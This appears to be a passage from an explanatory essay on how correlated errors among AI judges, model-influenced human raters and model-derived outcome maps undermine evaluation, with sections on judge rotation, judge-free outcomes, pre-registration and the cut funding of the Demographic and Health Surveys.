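Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could not raise that number above five. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding the five small models to six strong ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

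The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

A panel of judges also fails to remove an error that selection has picked out. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers, a second judge whose errors correlated with the first judge's at 0.6 overstated the winner's quality by 0.75. Ten such judges would overstate it by the same amount on average, because each repeats the same share of the selected error. Their average would be less noisy, so the company would report the same wrong figure with more confidence.

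Counting every vote as separate evidence adds to this false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the panel preferred one side. In up to 28% of the samples, the preference was significant when they counted each vote separately but not when they counted each pair once.

### Rotation and consensus

Having every judge grade every answer is expensive. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates the judges instead, so each grades an equal share of the answers. This costs no more than using a single judge, and differences in the judges' strictness cancel out in the average.

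The researchers tested the method with five models that both answered and graded 80 questions. With a single judge, the winner depended on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself tied for first when it was the only judge, but the five judges together ranked it last. They then allowed each method five grades per question and counted how often its top model differed from the full panel's.

| Who graded | Different top model |
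|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A randomly drawn judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges, on one answer per question | 27% |
| Five judges in rotation | 20% |

The standard here was the panel's own ranking, so these figures show how well rotation reproduces the panel and not whether the panel is right. In simplified form, Zhu and colleagues write the score from judge $\ell$ as

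$$X_\ell=\mu+\gamma_\ell+\text{noise},\qquad \sum_\ell \gamma_\ell=0$$

where μ is the average that the whole panel would give and $\gamma_\ell$ is how far the judge departs from it. Suppose the five judges' errors are +3, +2, +1, 0 and −1 points. Their departures from the panel average are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, which rotation cancels. The average error of +1 is part of μ, so it stays.

Each model gave itself a fifth of its grades. A fairer comparison of two models uses only the grades from the other three judges. By the published averages, Gemini 3 Flash still beats GPT-5.2 on those grades, by 8.56 to 8.40 out of 10.

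In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models compare one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts gave every model an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The researchers then trained a small neural network, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten. The network did this by changing how much each verdict moved the ratings, partly according to how closely the answers resembled the judge's own.

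On 100 new questions, the adjustment reduced the spread between judges by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. However, the plain average of the ten judges' scores had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, so the adjustment seems most useful to someone who can run only one judge.

Closer agreement did not always mean better judgment. When Zhang and colleagues withheld information about the judge's own answer, the spread fell by 66%, slightly more than when they included it, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51. They call this a "false consensus" and acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share. In the five-judge example, pulling everyone to the average would give the one accurate judge an error of +1.

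### Human raters who follow the model

People are less likely than models to repeat one another's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on its three sets of language questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate for people is rough because the paper simulates each person by drawing from a pool of 100 answers per question.

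Human ratings lose some of their independence if the raters see the model's answer first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people who labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the final labels. Evaluating the models against these labels significantly raised their measured performance, although the models' own labels had not changed.

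Checks on speed or attention would not have revealed the problem. In the main data set, people with suggestions spent 66 to 91 seconds on each quotation, compared with 54 seconds for people without them, though part of the difference may be due to an extra question about the suggestions. People with suggestions also felt more confident, and they failed basic comprehension checks about as often as people without them.

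Such influence can badly distort an audit. In the earlier example, a judge passed 80% of 400 answers and experts passed 71%, so the company corrected the judge's overall pass rate from 82% to 73%. Suppose the experts had seen the judge's verdicts and adopted them in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. They would have passed 75.5%, and the company would have reported 77.5% instead of 73%.

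Raters may also give the work to a language model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers that a model seemed to have written. The paper also cites earlier estimates that about a third of online workers use models for such tasks. These figures concern writing, and raters who only have to click a score may use models less. Preventing workers from copying and pasting reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

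If raters consult a model related to the judge, their labels will repeat some of the judge's errors, and the audit will miss those errors. A company can reduce this risk by having raters work under supervision, without access to the judge's verdicts or to other models.

Supervised raters need not cost more than online workers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and models at interpreting the word "they". Online workers cost about $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the price to $93 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $69 per 100 and were more accurate than the online workers who described themselves as experts in English. At the students' rate, the 400 labels in the audit would cost about $275, although physicians or lawyers would charge much more.

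### Outcomes that need no judge

Some outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion of an answer or a satellite image. They protect against circularity better than a new judge does, but each covers only part of what people care about.

| Outcome | What it establishes | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Program test | The code gives the expected result for the tested inputs | Other inputs, security, and whether the tests match what the user wanted |
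| Computer-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem |
| Administrative record | An office registered an event, such as a school enrolment | People who never reach the office, and the quality of the service |
| Physical measurement | The value of a quantity such as a child's weight | Savings, debts, distress and anything else without an instrument |
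| Household survey | What people report and interviewers observe | People who moved away or refused, and changes between visits |

A model that helps prepare a test can build its own errors into it. Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders of $100 or more, and the model writing both the program and its tests misreads this as more than $100. Every test passes, but a customer who spends exactly $100 pays full price. A person or an unrelated process should therefore write at least some of the tests from the original request.

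Computer-checked proofs have a similar weakness. The checker reliably verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a model may have translated the problem into that statement. If the translation includes contradictory assumptions, the statement can be proved without solving the original problem. Someone who understands the problem needs to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

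Even when administrative records contain no model error, the decision being evaluated can affect what gets recorded. If an agency pays families whose children attend school, head teachers may have a reason to record absent children as present. Household surveys can expose these false entries, and Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* describes such surveys as an independent check on official records. Outsiders also need the owner of the records to release them. According to Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day*, the US government's failure to publish HIV data makes it impossible to tell whether its spending is saving lives as intended.

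Physical instruments can measure physical outcomes without many of these problems. In the earlier study of a US pollution programme, ground monitors showed about twice the improvement that satellite-based estimates did. But no instrument measures household wealth, so an agency that wants to know about poverty still needs to visit or call people.

### Settling the rules in advance

An agency should choose its outcome measure before it chooses the decision model. Otherwise it may compare several follow-up maps and pick the one that agrees best with the map used to select the villages, mistaking agreement for accuracy. If the follow-up maps are about equally accurate, the one that agrees best probably shares the most error with the selection map.

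Choosing the main outcome late also makes a false success more likely. If a programme has no effect and an agency tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear significant. Naming one main outcome beforehand keeps the chance at 5%. The agency can still report the others if it labels them as secondary.

The evaluation data must also stay out of the decision model's training and tuning. An agency can ensure this by having someone else hold the audit villages' survey results until the model is final.

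The people who hold the data and measure the outcome should have nothing to gain from a good result. Like the interviewers in Togo, they should also not know who received help. But even when the evaluator is independent, the models can share errors. If the evaluator grades the answers of a company's model with a closely related model, the grade can be too high even though the evaluator has no reason to inflate it.

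The reference answers should also be checked for independence from the judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* does not use a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, because models such as GPT-4o and Claude supplied some of its reference answers. Judges from the same model families could score well on it by making the same mistakes as those models.

### The supply of household surveys

Independent measurement of African poverty depends heavily on the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), because developers use the surveys both to train and to check wealth maps. The US government ended its funding for the programme in early 2025, after about 40 years. Abdel Ghany (2026), a researcher at Oxford, told a UK parliamentary committee that the decision cancelled a contract worth about $237 million and affected roughly 60 planned surveys, including surveys in progress in 25 countries.

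The programme has survived in a smaller form. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave it an emergency grant of $39 million through June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. This money keeps the existing data available and supports interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries, while other donors and some governments pay for their own surveys. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the programme had released six new data sets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. The DHS Program says the data will remain free. But work on survey methods and training for national statisticians has stopped, and nobody has secured funding beyond 2028.

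Other surveys are at risk. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, 2025) reports that 45 of 65 national statistical offices had lost funding since January 2025, including all 11 in low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which about one in six were cancelled and three in ten delayed. Only about half of the offices contacted replied, so these shares may not hold for all poorer countries.

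Wealth maps can't simply replace surveys. With fewer new surveys, developers would have to train the maps on older data and would have less recent evidence of where the maps had become inaccurate. Users might not notice the loss, because the maps would still produce a number for every village.

Developers can respond by reserving more of the remaining surveys for checking. The newest map described earlier used about 70,000 survey clusters in 38 countries, so setting aside 500 would remove less than 1% of its data. Those 500 would be enough to estimate average errors across the continent, but they would provide only about 13 clusters per country. An agency working in one country would usually need a larger sample there or its own survey.

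How surveys are processed also matters. PRB reports that the DHS programme is developing AI tools to prepare data sets, draft reports and answer questions about the data. These tools do not replace interviews, but if an office ever used a model to fill in missing answers, it should mark those answers so that nobody later checks a map made by one model against the predictions of another.

### When only a model can measure

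War, floods or a lack of money can make surveys impossible. The Center for Global Development's *Impact Data Helped Saved PEPFAR. What About Everything Else?* (2026) notes that in 2025, after cuts to data collection, nobody knew where many of the people short of food were. Without surveys, an agency that refused to use predictions would have to guess or do nothing. The center's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* warns that missing evidence becomes an excuse for inaction.

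Relying on a model alone is easiest to justify when an agency must choose where to send help, since even a rough ranking can be better than none. It is also reasonable when the image shows the outcome directly, such as flooded fields or destroyed houses. It is much harder to justify for claims about how much a programme reduced hunger or poverty. An agency that has to make such claims should assign the aid by lottery if it can.

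An agency without a new survey can still report a range instead of a single number. In the village example, the decision scores of the selected villages were too low by an average of 3.1 points, and the related follow-up map put the paid villages at 35.6. If the two maps' errors are equally large and ρ lies between 0 and 1, the true average is between 35.6 and 38.7. With a poverty line of 40, the average shortfall is between 1.3 and 4.4 points. The agency needs an older survey to estimate the 3.1-point error, and the range does not account for an error that affects every village equally.

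At a minimum, anyone who publishes a result measured only by a model should disclose:

- that nobody observed the outcome independently, and why
- which models and versions made the decision and measured the result, and which data, labels or parent models they share
- when and where someone last checked the measuring model against independent observations, and how accurate it was among cases like those selected
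- how far shrinkage and shared error could change the result
- whether the outcome measure was fixed before the decision, and how many others the organisation tried

The same list applies to a company that has a language model grade conversations too private for people to read. The company could also ask some users for permission to have experts review their conversations. Those users may differ from the rest, so their conversations would not be a random audit sample, but the experts could still find mistakes that the model makes both when it answers and when it grades.
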